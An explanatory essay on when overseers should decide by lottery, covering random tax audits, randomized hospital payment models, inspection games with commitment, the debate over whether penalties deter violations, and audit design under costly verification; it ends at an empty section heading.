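# When overseers should decide by lottery: the cost and credibility of random audits, random rejections and randomized deployment

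## What does it mean to oversee by lottery, and why would anyone do it?

An overseer who decides by lottery lets chance, at stated probabilities, settle a decision that the overseer could have made by judgment. The overseer is whoever inspects, approves or deploys, such as a tax inspector or a company board. The decision might be whom to audit, which recommendation to reject or which option to put into use. "Lottery" here means the whole rule, including the odds, rather than a single draw. Decision theory and game theory both study such rules, and they appear at first to disagree about them. A basic result of decision theory is that no lottery beats the best option available, yet game theorists routinely work with problems in which any predictable plan loses.

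Tax audits are the most familiar example. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) accepts most returns as filed. According to the IRS's *Compliance presence*, it closed 497,621 audits in fiscal year 2025, and it chooses returns to audit by several methods, including computerized screening and random sampling. Its National Research Program audits a randomly selected group of taxpayers every year. These audits cover thousands of people and businesses, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate's *2026 Purple Book* (2025), a set of proposals to Congress from an independent office within the IRS.

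Suppose a board votes on proposed changes and, after every vote in favor, rolls a twenty-sided die and rejects the proposal on a 1. The economist Robin Hanson recommends a similar rule in *Decision Selection Bias*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He suggests that an organization that adopts proposals on the advice of betting markets randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted. Without random rejections, a rejection might be a sign that the organization knew something the traders did not, which would distort the traders' estimates of what happens when a proposal fails.

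A government agency can also let chance decide who gets a new system and who keeps the old one. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the US public health insurance program for older people, began paying some hospitals for five kinds of surgery under the Transforming Episode Accountability Model (TEAM). Hospitals in TEAM gain if spending on an operation and the care that follows stays below a target price, and from 2027 many will lose money if it does not. CMS chose the participating areas by stratified random sampling, sorting areas into groups and drawing at random from each, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Geographic areas* section prescribes. HFMA's *Hospitals can use 2026 to prepare for CMS TEAM bundled payment risk* (2026) reports that this selected nearly 750 hospitals in 188 markets. Most hospitals elsewhere stay with the old system until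 at least the end of 2030.

All of these overseers sometimes act against their own best guess. The IRS audits people whose returns give no cause for suspicion, and the board rejects a proposal it likes. CMS expects TEAM to improve care and cut spending, but withholds it from hospitals outside the chosen areas.

### An average cannot exceed its largest member

The objection to all this takes one line. Let v₁, …, vₙ be the expected values of the options, as the overseer sees them, and let the lottery pick option i with probability rᵢ. Then

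r₁v₁ + r₂v₂ + … + rₙvₙ ≤ max(v₁, …, vₙ),

because the left side is an average of the numbers on the right. Simply taking the best option does at least as well as any lottery. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, illustrates the point with rock-paper-scissors. If you think your opponent is even slightly more likely to play rock than either alternative, then playing paper every time is strictly better than any random choice.

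This result applies to research funders, several of which now award some grants by lottery. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) proves that a funder with a complete probability model of reviews and proposal quality never needs a lottery, because some fixed choice maximizes the expected value of its utility function, whatever that function is. The Swiss National Science Foundation has such a model and uses it to decide which proposals near the funding line enter a draw. Judged by its own model, the foundation may be giving up value by drawing lots.

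The two sides of the inequality are equal only when every option the lottery might pick is tied for best, as *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) also notes. A lottery over equally good options therefore does no worse than choosing the best one, and it can save effort. Elster (1987), in *Taming Chance*, adds that options may be equal only as far as anyone knows, and that the difference may be too small to justify finding the better one. This is a large part of the funders' case. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) describes the usual design: the strongest proposals get money automatically, the weakest get none, and those in the middle enter a draw with equal chances, which spares reviewers from arguing over small differences. But the middle group has sharp cutoffs, so the lottery can treat nearly equal proposals very differently. In real review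 data, changing one review by one point could move a proposal's chance of selection by more than 0.3.

The board with the die is in a different position because it has already decided that the proposal is better than the status quo. Its lottery sometimes keeps the status quo anyway, which tie-breaking can't justify.

### Where the argument stops applying

The proof treats the values v₁, …, vₙ as fixed, whichever lottery the overseer chooses. Icard states explicitly that the state of the world must not depend causally on the odds. This assumption fails when someone on the other side learns the odds and responds to them.

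Suppose an inspector can visit one of two warehouses each night, and a thief who knows the inspector's rule will break into one of them. If the rule is "always east", the thief goes west, and vice versa. Each fixed rule catches the thief 0% of the time, so their average is also 0%. But an inspector who tosses a coin catches the thief half the time, whichever warehouse the thief picks. In the proof, the thief's choice was part of the background, but here it changes with the rule.

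The gain depends on what the thief can see. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) models the defense of a network against an attacker and makes the same point, that randomizing can help the defender only because the attacker responds to the probabilities and not to the current draw. If the thief can watch the inspector set out each night, the coin flip is worthless. If the thief cannot learn the rule at all, the argument from averages applies again, and an inspector who expects a break-in at the west warehouse should go west.

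An inspector who decides by coin flip is using what game theorists call a mixed strategy, a plan that picks among actions with fixed probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In Icard's simplified football penalty, the only equilibrium has the kicker and goalkeeper each choosing left or right with equal probability. In the inspection game, one side chooses whether to inspect and the other whether to violate a rule, and the only equilibrium is also mixed, as *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) explains.

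An overseer who has chosen the odds for a lottery still has to follow them. Elster cites casual evidence that university examiners deliberately vary their topics from year to year instead of drawing them at random, a habit that students could in theory exploit. Language models showed a similar weakness in *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026). When they had to follow prescribed odds without a randomizing tool, they usually took the likelier action, but they matched the odds closely when they had the tool.

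An overseer can also announce the odds. A commitment is a binding promise to follow a stated rule or lottery, made known to the other side before it acts. A tax office makes one if it publishes its audit rate before people file and cannot change it afterwards. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, describe an inspector who becomes the "leader" of the game in this way. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) points to security models in which the defender's policy has to be both random and announced, because the announcement steers the attacker. It also warns that these models are hard to apply because very little is known about how attackers value the possible outcomes. Odds can affect advisers as well as attackers. For example, a paid forecaster may misreport unless every option has some chance of being adopted.

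Overseers also randomize to gather evidence, which is useful even when no one is trying to outwit them. An office that audits only the returns its formula flags never finds out what is in the others. The IRS uses random audits to update its formula and to estimate the "tax gap", the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay. The British tax authority, HMRC, also uses random enquiries as one of its main sources for measuring the gap. After a congressional hearing in 1995, the IRS came under pressure to stop an earlier program of random audits, and about a decade passed before it started them again. According to the National Taxpayer Advocate's *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024), the formulas went out of date in the meantime, which probably led to more audits of compliant people and less revenue. This is a judgment rather than the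 result of a measured comparison, but the mechanism is plausible.

CMS gives a similar reason for making TEAM compulsory. Its *TEAM Frequently Asked Questions* says that voluntary schemes suffer from dropouts and selection bias. Hospitals that expect to do well are more likely to sign up, so their results would be a poor guide to everyone else's.

Icard lays out a Bayesian reply to this. An experimenter with settled beliefs about every relevant factor could work out which assignment of treatments would be most informative and use that one, so randomizing would add nothing. That is correct, but few overseers have beliefs that complete, and many have to convince someone else. A skeptic who might suspect the agency of picking promising hospitals has less to complain about if they were drawn by lot. Elster notes that randomizing also guards against researchers' own unconscious bias, since a doctor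 may give the new treatment to healthier patients without realizing it.

Overseers also have to choose whom to inspect because hardly any can afford to inspect everyone. The IRS reports that over the past decade the number of returns has risen while the resources for auditing them have fallen. Even among individuals who reported income of $10 million or more for 2021, it audited only 6.6%, and it audited 0.9% of those who reported between $1 million and $5 million.

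A tight budget is a reason to audit few people, but not by itself a reason to pick them by lottery. If the IRS knew who was cheating, it would audit them. A lottery becomes useful when the remaining returns look alike, or when taxpayers would learn any fixed rule and exploit it. In the second case, a lottery lets the IRS expose everyone to some risk of an audit while paying for only a few. The odds need not be equal. Elster suggests that the police could pursue serious crimes with higher probability and still leave minor offenders unsure of escaping.

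Theorists have found other gaps in the argument from averages:

- Goldberg and colleagues consider a funder who cannot attach probabilities to the outcomes at all and wants the best guarantee in the worst case. If two proposals compete for one grant and the evidence can't rank them, funding either outright might miss the better one for certain. A coin toss finds it half the time, whatever the true ranking.
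- Icard's main exception is limited memory. In one of his examples a driver will pass 35 stop signs, and each stop wears the car more than the last. The best plan is to stop at 32 and run three. A driver who cannot remember previous stops can't follow that plan, and does better running each sign with probability 0.1 than always stopping or always running.
- *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) traces the result to the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that mixing the same third lottery into two others never reverses a preference between them. People whose preferences violate the axiom can strictly prefer to randomize.
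- Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, defends deciding at random on the ground that it reduces regret.

These exceptions are real, but they matter little to an overseer with usable probabilities, written records and ordinary preferences. Such an overseer can justify picking an option it believes is worse only if someone reacts to the odds or the draw can teach it something. Both reasons matter more when the budget is tight.

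### What the lottery costs, and why anyone should believe it

Two questions run through the whole subject. What does the lottery cost? And why should anyone believe that the overseer will obey it?

An overseer who decides by lottery loses expected value because the lottery sometimes picks an option that the overseer thinks is worse. If the proposals that a board approves are worth $100,000 each on average, a 5% chance of random rejection costs it an average of $5,000 per approved proposal. Hanson's rule limits this loss by randomly rejecting some approved changes but never randomly approving rejected ones. He thinks skipping a change now and then is much less harmful than making one that the organization had decided against. That seems right in most cases, since a skipped improvement leaves things as they were, while a bad change can do damage.

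Some of the burden of a lottery falls on people who had no say in the rule, so an overseer that counts only its own losses will underestimate the total. The National Taxpayer Advocate complains that random audits turn even fully compliant taxpayers into "guinea pigs" who pay for professional help, spend time gathering documents and endure stress. The office wants Congress to compensate people whose audits don't change their tax. In 1995 a House committee proposed a tax credit of up to $3,000 for this, but it never became law.

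A promise to follow a lottery is hard to believe because a lottery looks different before and after the draw. Ex ante means before the other side has acted or the draw has taken place, and ex post means afterwards. Auditing an honest taxpayer can be worthwhile ex ante, as part of a rule that deters cheating, but look like a waste ex post. Elster borrows an example from the game theorists Luce and Raiffa in which a military commander whose plan has ended in ruin tells a congressional investigation that he chose it by throwing dice. Throwing dice may have been the best policy, but Elster advises a self-interested commander against it because people judge by results.

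The board with the die faces the same pressure. It has just approved a proposal, and the die shows a 1. The proposal is no worse than it was before the roll, and the board could easily roll again. Credibility is how much reason others have to believe that the overseer will run the stated lottery and obey the result. A board that rolls in public and has never overridden a result has more credibility than one that rolls in private. CMS has removed one obvious way to escape its own draw by not allowing hospitals in the selected areas to appeal to be excluded.

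Even a promise that everyone believes may leave the overseer exposed. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that when the overseer's best commitment is random, for almost all payoffs the other side has a second reply that is just as good for itself but worse for the overseer. For example, a taxpayer who is exactly indifferent between paying and cheating might cheat. An overseer will therefore usually want to set the odds slightly beyond the point of indifference, which means giving up slightly more.

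Elster describes in a footnote how a tax office may be tempted to announce the pattern of audits that deters the most people but use the one that collects the most in fines and unpaid tax. The office works in secret, and the public can't infer the true pattern from what it sees, so nothing forces the two to match.

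## How often should an inspector inspect, and what does a binding promise add?

Suppose a factory must treat its waste water, and an inspector may or may not visit on a given day. The gains and losses below, which could be in thousands of dollars, are measured against a day when the factory complies and the inspector doesn't visit. If the factory dumps its waste untreated, it gains 2 when there is no visit and loses 8 when the inspector catches it. A visit costs the inspector 1. Unnoticed dumping costs the inspector 10, while catching it limits the damage to 2, on top of the 1 for the visit.

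| | Factory complies | Factory dumps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspector visits | inspector −1, factory 0 | inspector −3, factory −8 |
| Inspector stays away | inspector 0, factory 0 | inspector −10, factory 2 |

The inspector and the factory cannot settle on a fixed pair of choices. If the inspector always visits, the factory complies, and the visits waste money. If the inspector then stays away, the factory dumps, which makes a visit worthwhile again.

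How often would the inspector have to come to make dumping unprofitable? If visits have probability p, a factory that dumps can expect

2(1 − p) − 8p = 2 − 10p,

while a factory that complies gets 0. Dumping stops paying when p reaches 2/(2 + 8) = 0.2. This is the deterrence threshold, the lowest inspection probability at which violating no longer pays. It equals the gain from an undetected violation divided by the sum of that gain and the loss on getting caught.

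The threshold of 0.2 assumes that a visit always exposes the dumping. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) allows for inspectors who miss violations. If a visit reveals a violation with probability λ, the factory's threshold becomes 0.2/λ. An inspector who spots the dumping half the time has to come on 40% of days, and one who spots it less than a fifth of the time can't deter the factory even by coming every day.

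### The equilibrium without a promise

Suppose first that the inspector can't promise anything and that both sides choose simultaneously. In equilibrium, the inspector visits with probability 0.2 and the factory dumps just often enough to make visits worth their cost. If the factory always complied, the inspector would do better to stay home. When the factory dumps with probability q, a visit costs the inspector 1 + 2q on average and staying away costs 10q. These are equal at q = 1/8, where either choice costs 1.25.

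In equilibrium, the inspector visits on a fifth of days and the factory dumps on an eighth of days. The factory dumps without being inspected on one day in ten. It gains nothing from dumping on average, because at an inspection rate of 0.2 dumping and complying are both worth 0 to it. The inspector loses an average of 1.25 a day.

Rasmusen (1992), in *Comment on Tullock, Hechter, and Wildavsky*, argues that a mixed equilibrium only requires each side's actions to look random to the other side, so it doesn't depend on the implausible idea that a factory manager tosses a weighted coin every morning. The manager might dump whenever the treatment plant needs cleaning, which the inspector can't observe. Rasmusen also cites an interpretation by the game theorist John Harsanyi, in which small hidden differences give each person a firm preference for one action. One factory in eight would then dump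 and the other seven comply, and the inspector couldn't tell which was which.

The players may not need to calculate either. Kolokoltsov and colleagues model a large population whose members occasionally copy whoever seems to be doing better. Violation spreads when the inspection rate is below the threshold, because violators then earn more than compliers, and shrinks when the rate is above it.

### Do harsher penalties reduce violations?

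The inspector's rate of 0.2 and the factory's rate of 1/8 each depend only on the other side's payoffs, because each is the rate that leaves the other side indifferent. If the factory's loss on getting caught rises from 8 to 18, the threshold falls to 2/20 = 0.1, so the inspector visits half as often. But the factory still dumps on one day in eight, because the inspector's payoffs haven't changed. The inspector's expected cost also stays at 1.25, because the damage from the extra uncaught dumping exactly offsets the savings on visits.

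The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument famous in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989). He contrasts someone without an umbrella who wonders whether it will rain with a driver who wonders whether the police are patrolling. Police respond to what drivers do, whereas the chance of rain doesn't depend on who carries an umbrella. He calls treating the police like the weather the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". In equilibrium, changing the size of a penalty changes how often the authorities enforce the law but not how often people break it.

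If the factory responded to the heavier penalty by dumping less, visits would find too little to justify their cost. The inspector would then visit less often, and dumping would become profitable again. Rasmusen gives a similar example from American football. If a quarterback grows jealous of the players who catch his passes, he still passes as often as before, but the defenders guard against passes less.

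By the same logic, the way to reduce dumping is to change the inspector's payoffs. If a visit cost 0.5 instead of 1, the factory would dump on one day in sixteen, and the inspector would still visit on one day in five.

One of several objections to this argument is that it depends on who receives the penalty. In the running example, nobody receives the 8 that the factory loses. If it were a fine that the inspector kept, a visit would cost the inspector 1 + 2q − 8q on average, and the equilibrium rate of dumping would fall to 1/16. Raising the fine to 18 would lower the rate to 1/26. Kolokoltsov and colleagues also let the inspector keep the fine in their model, and higher fines reduce violations in their formula. The paradox therefore applies to prison terms or lost licenses, but less well to an agency funded by its fines.

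Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, call Tsebelis's result the "Payoff Irrelevance Proposition." They show that when both sides choose at once, it holds only if they pick from separate options rather than along a continuous scale, and only if the change in payoffs is small enough. For example, if the penalty were so light that a factory still made a profit when caught, it would dump every day. Raising the penalty enough to make getting caught unprofitable would cut dumping to one day in eight. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also show that the proposition fails if the policymaker moves first, as an inspector does by making a binding promise.

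Others doubted that a single meeting between two players is the right model. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), William Bianco argues that the game should be repeated and Peter Ordeshook that it needs more than two players, while Tsebelis defends the original analysis. Models with more players can still give counterintuitive results. *Detection and Deterrence in the Economics of Corruption* (Spengler, 2014) adds a corruptible official to the inspector and the offender, and in its model heavier penalties for people who offer bribes make corruption more likely.

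### What people do in the laboratory

If Tsebelis is right, that would help explain why some field studies find that tougher sentences deter crime and others find no effect. But in the field it is hard to know what else changed along with the sentences. The sociologist Heiko Rauhut tested the argument directly with 196 students at the University of Leipzig and reported the results in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009). *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) describes the design in detail.

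The students first earned money in a quiz. Half of them became "inspectees", who could steal from each other, and half became inspectors. They kept these roles for 30 rounds, but the computer put them into new groups each round, so nobody could build a reputation with a particular opponent. When an inspectee stole, the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector could pay 5 points to check one inspectee and earned 10 if that person had stolen. A caught thief paid 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some sessions began with the mild penalty and others with the harsh one.

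In equilibrium, the theft rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for catching someone, so it is 5/10 whatever the penalty. The inspection rate equals the thief's gain divided by the penalty, so it is 5/6 with the mild penalty and 5/25 with the harsh one. This formula differs slightly from the factory's because the thief here keeps the 5 points even when caught. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the averages for each round.

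| | Predicted | Observed, mild penalty first | Observed, harsh penalty first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thefts, mild penalty | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Thefts, harsh penalty | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspections, mild penalty | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspections, harsh penalty | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Inspectors inspected less often when the penalty rose, as Tsebelis's argument predicts, but the drop was much smaller than predicted. Thefts also fell, which the theory rules out. In an earlier analysis, *Crime and Punishment* (2006), Rauhut estimated that the harsh penalty reduced the theft rate by about 21 percentage points and the inspection rate by about 15.

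The thieves' behavior makes more sense given the inspectors' mistakes. Under the harsh penalty, even an inspection rate of 31% made a theft lose 2.75 points on average, so stealing less was sensible. Under the mild penalty, even a rate of 64% left thieves about 1.2 points ahead, so stealing more was sensible. The thieves adjusted in the right direction but not fully, since a perfectly calculating thief would have stolen every time under the mild penalty and never under the harsh one.

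Rauhut and Junker therefore conclude that punishment deters crime because people are not fully rational. They simulated agents who learn from experience, then added random noise to their decisions. Without noise, theft and inspection rates rose and fell in response to each other, and their averages matched the equilibrium. The agents behaved most like the students when about half of each decision was noise. This is suggestive, but Rauhut and Junker acknowledge that the results depend on the kind of noise they chose, and a model that is half noise doesn't explain much about why the inspectors were so sluggish. The inspectors' low stakes may have contributed. According to Rauhut's 2006 analysis, a point was worth ten cents to an inspectee but only two cents to an inspector, so an unnecessary inspection cost the inspector just ten cents.

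*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) reports a later experiment with 200 subjects, which varied the inspectors' incentives instead of the penalty. Game theory predicts that stronger incentives to inspect reduce crime and leave the number of inspections unchanged. Crime did fall, but inspections rose. In both experiments, people responded to their opponents' incentives, as the theory predicts, but also to their own, which it does not predict.

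Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, compared fines for people who break a rule with bonuses for people who keep it. Standard theory predicts that fines deter violations but bonuses encourage them. Bonuses can have this effect if the inspector has to pay them. In the running example, if the inspector pays the factory 1 whenever a visit finds it complying, visits become less attractive. The inspector is then willing to visit only if the factory dumps on at least 2/9 of days, up from 1/8. In the experiment, fines did deter violations.

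In Spengler's pilot test of the three-player corruption game, average behavior sometimes moved in the direction the theory predicted, but neither the size of the effects nor how individuals played matched the theory.

On this evidence, higher penalties reduce violations, at least over a few dozen rounds, contrary to the strict claim that they have no effect. The weaker claim that inspectors inspect less often when penalties rise, and so offset part of the reduction, is well supported. However, Rauhut's inspectors could not announce an inspection rate and bind themselves to it.

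### What the inspector gains by going first

Suppose the inspector commits to visiting with probability p. If p is below 0.2, the factory dumps every day and the inspector's expected cost is 3p + 10(1 − p). If p is above 0.2, the factory complies every day and the inspector's expected cost is p, which covers only the visits.

| Promised inspection rate | The factory's response | Inspector's expected cost per day |
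| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | dumps | 9.30 |
| 0.19 | dumps | 8.67 |
| 0.20 | complies | 0.20 |
| 0.21 | complies | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | complies | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | complies | 1.00 |

The best promise is to visit with a daily probability of 0.2, or slightly more. The inspector visits exactly as often as in the equilibrium without a promise, but dumping stops and the expected cost falls from 1.25 to 0.2. Even a binding promise to visit every day, at a cost of 1, would be better than no promise.

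The game theorist Michael Maschler noticed this in 1966, in work on sequences of inspections. He imagined an inspector who spins a roulette wheel in each period and inspects if the wheel calls for it. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves a general version for any game with two choices on each side, provided two conditions hold. The first is that preferences are circular, as in the running example, where the inspector wants to visit only if the factory dumps and the factory wants to dump only if the inspector stays away. The second is that an inspector visiting at the threshold rate prefers that the factory comply. The inspector's best commitment is then to visit at the same rate as in the equilibrium without a promise, and making that commitment always leaves the inspector better off.

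The example shows where the gain comes from. When the inspector visits on a fifth of days, compliance costs it 0.2 and dumping costs it 8.6. Without a promise, the factory dumps an eighth of the time, so the inspector's cost is

7/8 × 0.2 + 1/8 × 8.6 = 1.25.

A promise removes the second term. It takes nothing from the factory, which expects 0 in both cases.

At exactly 0.2, complying and dumping are equally good for the factory, but it must comply for an equilibrium to exist. If it dumped, the inspector would want to promise slightly more, say 0.21, which makes complying strictly better for the factory. But 0.201 would achieve the same with fewer inspections, and 0.2001 with fewer still, so there would be no best promise and hence no equilibrium. Maschler had instead assumed that an indifferent inspectee picks the action that is better for the inspector, while noting that the inspector could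 get almost the same result without that assumption by promising a little more.

Promising 0.21 instead of 0.2 costs the inspector only 0.01 more per day, while promising 0.19 costs over 8 more. An inspector who isn't sure of the factory's payoffs should therefore err on the high side. If dumping gains the factory 3, for example, the threshold is 3/11, or about 0.27. A promise of 0.3 would cover this and cost only 0.1 more per day than a promise of 0.2. Many of the Leipzig students kept stealing when the inspection rate was well above the level at which theft stopped paying, which suggests another reason for caution, although nobody had told them the rate in advance.

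Heavier penalties also deter violations once the inspector has committed to an inspection rate, as Hirshleifer and Rasmusen point out. Suppose the inspector can promise a rate of at most 0.15. The factory dumps if it loses 8 when caught but complies if it loses 18, and the inspector can't then inspect less, because its promise is binding. If the inspector is free to choose its promise, the heavier penalty lets it lower the rate to 0.1, which halves its cost.

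As von Stengel observes, the inspector is the natural leader, the player who commits first, because a factory with a legal duty to treat its waste can't openly announce that it will sometimes dump it. The factory would benefit from the role too. If it could bind itself to dump on slightly less than one day in eight, visits wouldn't be worth their cost, the inspector would stay away, and the factory would gain almost 0.25 a day.

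Once the factory believes the promise and complies, both sides know that every visit will find nothing, so the inspector could save 1 by skipping a visit. Without a promise, one visit in eight catches the factory dumping, which gives the inspector a reason to go. The price of randomization in this example is the 0.2 a day spent on visits that the inspector knows will find nothing. If the factory suspects that the inspector will skip them, it starts dumping again, and the two sides return to the equilibrium that costs the inspector 1.25. The inspector therefore needs something that forces it to go, and the factory needs a way to check that the wheel was fair.

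### A few inspections spread over many days

So far the inspector could hold a new lottery every day, with no limit on the number of visits. Many real inspectors have a fixed number of visits to use over a longer time. Early theorists usually assumed such a limit. Their work grew out of attempts in the 1960s to work out how the United States and the Soviet Union could monitor arms control agreements. In a game devised by the mathematician Melvin Dresher, an inspector has a given number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. The other side may violate the treaty at most once, and it sees each inspection, so it can count how many are left. An inspection in the same period as the violation always detects it, and the game then ends.

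Suppose there are three periods and one inspection. The inspectee gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 if caught. Von Stengel calls the ratio of these two numbers the penalty factor, b, so here b = 1. The game is easiest to solve by working backwards.

- *One period left.* If the inspector still has the inspection, it uses it for certain, and the inspectee complies and gets 0. If the inspection has gone, the inspectee violates and gets 1.
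- *Two periods left, inspection unused.* The inspector inspects now with probability p. Violating now gives the inspectee (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. Waiting gives it p, because it can violate safely in the last period if the inspector has used up the inspection now. These are equal at p = 1/3, and the inspectee expects 1/3.
- *Three periods left.* Violating now again gives 1 − 2p. Waiting gives 1 if the inspector inspects now and 1/3 if not, or p + (1 − p)/3. These are equal at p = 1/4, and the inspectee expects 1/2.

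So the inspector inspects with probability 1/4 in the first period, 1/3 in the second if it hasn't inspected yet, and 1 in the third if it still hasn't. The overall probability of inspection is therefore 1/4 in the first period, 1/4 in the second and 1/2 in the third.

Von Stengel gives a formula for any number of periods n and inspections m. Define

s(n, m) = C(n, 0)bᵐ + C(n, 1)bᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(n, m),

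where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. As long as there are fewer inspections than periods left, the inspector should inspect now with probability s(n − 1, m − 1)/s(n, m). With a single inspection this comes to 1/(n + b), which gives the 1/4 and 1/3 above. If getting caught ends the game but carries no further penalty, so that b = 0, the formula becomes m/n, and every possible schedule of inspections is equally likely. The heavier the penalty, the more the inspector holds back for later.

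In Dresher's game, the inspectee can violate only once. Von Stengel allows several violations with different rewards, and has in mind a country that steals nuclear material bit by bit, where the last theft might be the most valuable because it completes a bomb. The optimal inspection probabilities are the same however many violations the inspectee plans, even though the inspector doesn't find out whether a violation took place in a period without an inspection, and so can't know how many more to expect. With three periods, one inspection and two planned violations, the inspector still inspects in the first period with probability 1/4. Von Stengel proves that this result fails unless the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. There does not seem to be a simple intuition for the result. Von Stengel looked for one and concluded that the algebra was the best explanation available.

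If the inspector commits to these same probabilities by spinning Maschler's roulette wheel in each period, the inspectee complies as long as any inspections remain. Once they run out, it violates in every remaining period, up to the number of violations it had planned, so the inspector never catches a violation. In the example with one planned violation, the inspectee waits for the inspection and then violates. It succeeds if the inspection comes in the first or second period, which happens half the time. If the inspection comes in the third, no period is left for a violation.

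In the factory example, the factory's loss from getting caught is four times its gain from dumping, so b = 4. If the inspector has one visit to use over three days and the factory plans to dump at most once, the inspector should visit with probability 1/7 on the first day, 1/6 on the second if the visit is still unused, and 1 on the third if it is still unused then. Excluding the price of the visit, a commitment cuts the inspector's expected loss over the three days from about 7.1 to about 2.9, because the factory then dumps only if the visit comes on one of the first two days, which has probability 2/7.

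That is a large improvement, but it falls well short of the full compliance that the inspector achieved with a fresh draw every day. Under the quota, the factory knows after the single visit that no other is coming. Under the daily draw, the chance of a visit tomorrow is still 0.2 even after a visit today. The daily draw also uses fewer visits, averaging 0.6 over the three days compared with the quota's one.

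Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify an overall inspection frequency and a public randomizing device instead of a fixed number of inspections. The inspector would then need a budget that can cover extra visits. Over three days, the daily draw results in two or three visits about 10% of the time, and the factory has to believe that the inspector will pay for them.

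## Which promises does a random audit depend on, and what happens when they fail?

The factory's inspector had to keep only one promise, to visit at the stated rate. In many other audits, a taxpayer, a borrower or a regulated firm knows something that the overseer doesn't and reports it, and the overseer acts on the report. The overseer can find out whether the report is true only by paying for an audit. Economists call this costly state verification. They usually start by assuming full commitment, meaning that the overseer can bind itself both to the odds of an audit and to what it will do afterwards.

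The economist Robert Townsend studied such a problem in 1979, in which an investor can't see how much an entrepreneur has earned. In his solution, the investor audits every low report and no high ones. *Tight Samurai Accountant* (Kattwinkel and Preusser, 2025) shows that an efficient scheme without random audits always works like debt. The borrower either repays a fixed amount or goes through an audit and loses everything.

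Auditing every low report is more than deterrence requires. Suppose traders have earned either 20 or 100, and a tax office wants 60 from those who earned 100. A trader who reports 20 can't pay more than 20. If the office audits a report of 20 with probability a and takes everything from a liar, a high earner who reports 20 expects to lose

100a + 20(1 − a) = 20 + 80a.

This reaches 60 when a = 0.5, so the office can skip half the audits and still deter the lie. Border and Sobel allowed for random audits of this kind in *Samurai Accountant* (1987), and Mookherjee and Png showed in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989) that such audits can also arise when the borrower dislikes risk.

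Now suppose the office wants low earners to pay only 10 on average. If it asks each of them for 10, lying becomes cheaper, and the office has to audit 5/9 of low reports. It needs to audit only half of them if it instead takes 20 from everyone who reports 20 and refunds all of it to those whom an audit finds honest. An honest low earner still pays 10 on average, but a liar never collects the refund. Kattwinkel and Preusser find that, in general, the overseer should make the refund after a clean audit as large as possible before it gives anything back to people it hasn't audited, because a refund without an audit attracts liars.

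### Why an honest firm should hope for an audit

*Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies an overseer with a fixed number of audits. In its main example, a regulator gives free carbon permits to several firms but has only enough staff to audit some of them. Every firm wants as many permits as possible. The regulator wants each firm to have the number justified by its costs of cutting emissions, which only the firm knows.

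The best plan has a cutoff. A firm that asks for less than the cutoff gets the cutoff amount without an audit. A firm that asks for more may be audited at random, and the chance rises with the size of its request. If an audit shows that the firm told the truth, it gets everything it asked for. If it lied, it gets nothing. A firm that isn't audited gets less than it asked for, even though the regulator believes it.

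Brzustowski and Erlanson solve an example with two firms and one audit, in which each firm's justified amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The cutoff is about 0.16, and their formulas give these values:

| Justified amount | Chance of an audit | Permits if audited | Permits if not audited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0% | – | 0.16 |
| 0.30 | 30% | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 59% | 0.50 | 0.39 |
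| 0.80 | 77% | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 1.00 | 82% | 1.00 | 0.89 |

A firm that lies keeps its permits only if it escapes an audit. For every request above the cutoff, the chance of escaping multiplied by the permits given to an unaudited firm is 0.16, so all lies are equally unattractive to the firm. If one lie were less attractive than the rest, the regulator would be auditing it more than necessary or withholding permits for no reason.

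Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, had already solved a similar problem for an overseer who audits a given report either always or never. When audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a "threshold with an escape clause", which lets the agent do anything up to a limit, or request an audit and get whatever the audit justifies. Brzustowski and Erlanson compare this rule with random audits in a large population of firms. For one of the audit costs they use, their formulas imply that the regulator audits 50% of firms under the threshold rule and 37% under random audits. Random audits reduce the regulator's total loss, including the cost of the audits, by about 23%.

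Randomization here hurts honest firms that aren't audited. Brzustowski and Erlanson concede that this may look unfair, because two equally honest firms can end up with different amounts. They compare it to research funders' lotteries, which people have defended as fairer than the alternative. But those funders use lotteries to choose between proposals they can't tell apart, whereas this regulator deliberately gives some firms less than it thinks they should have.

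### Once everyone is honest, an audit is a waste

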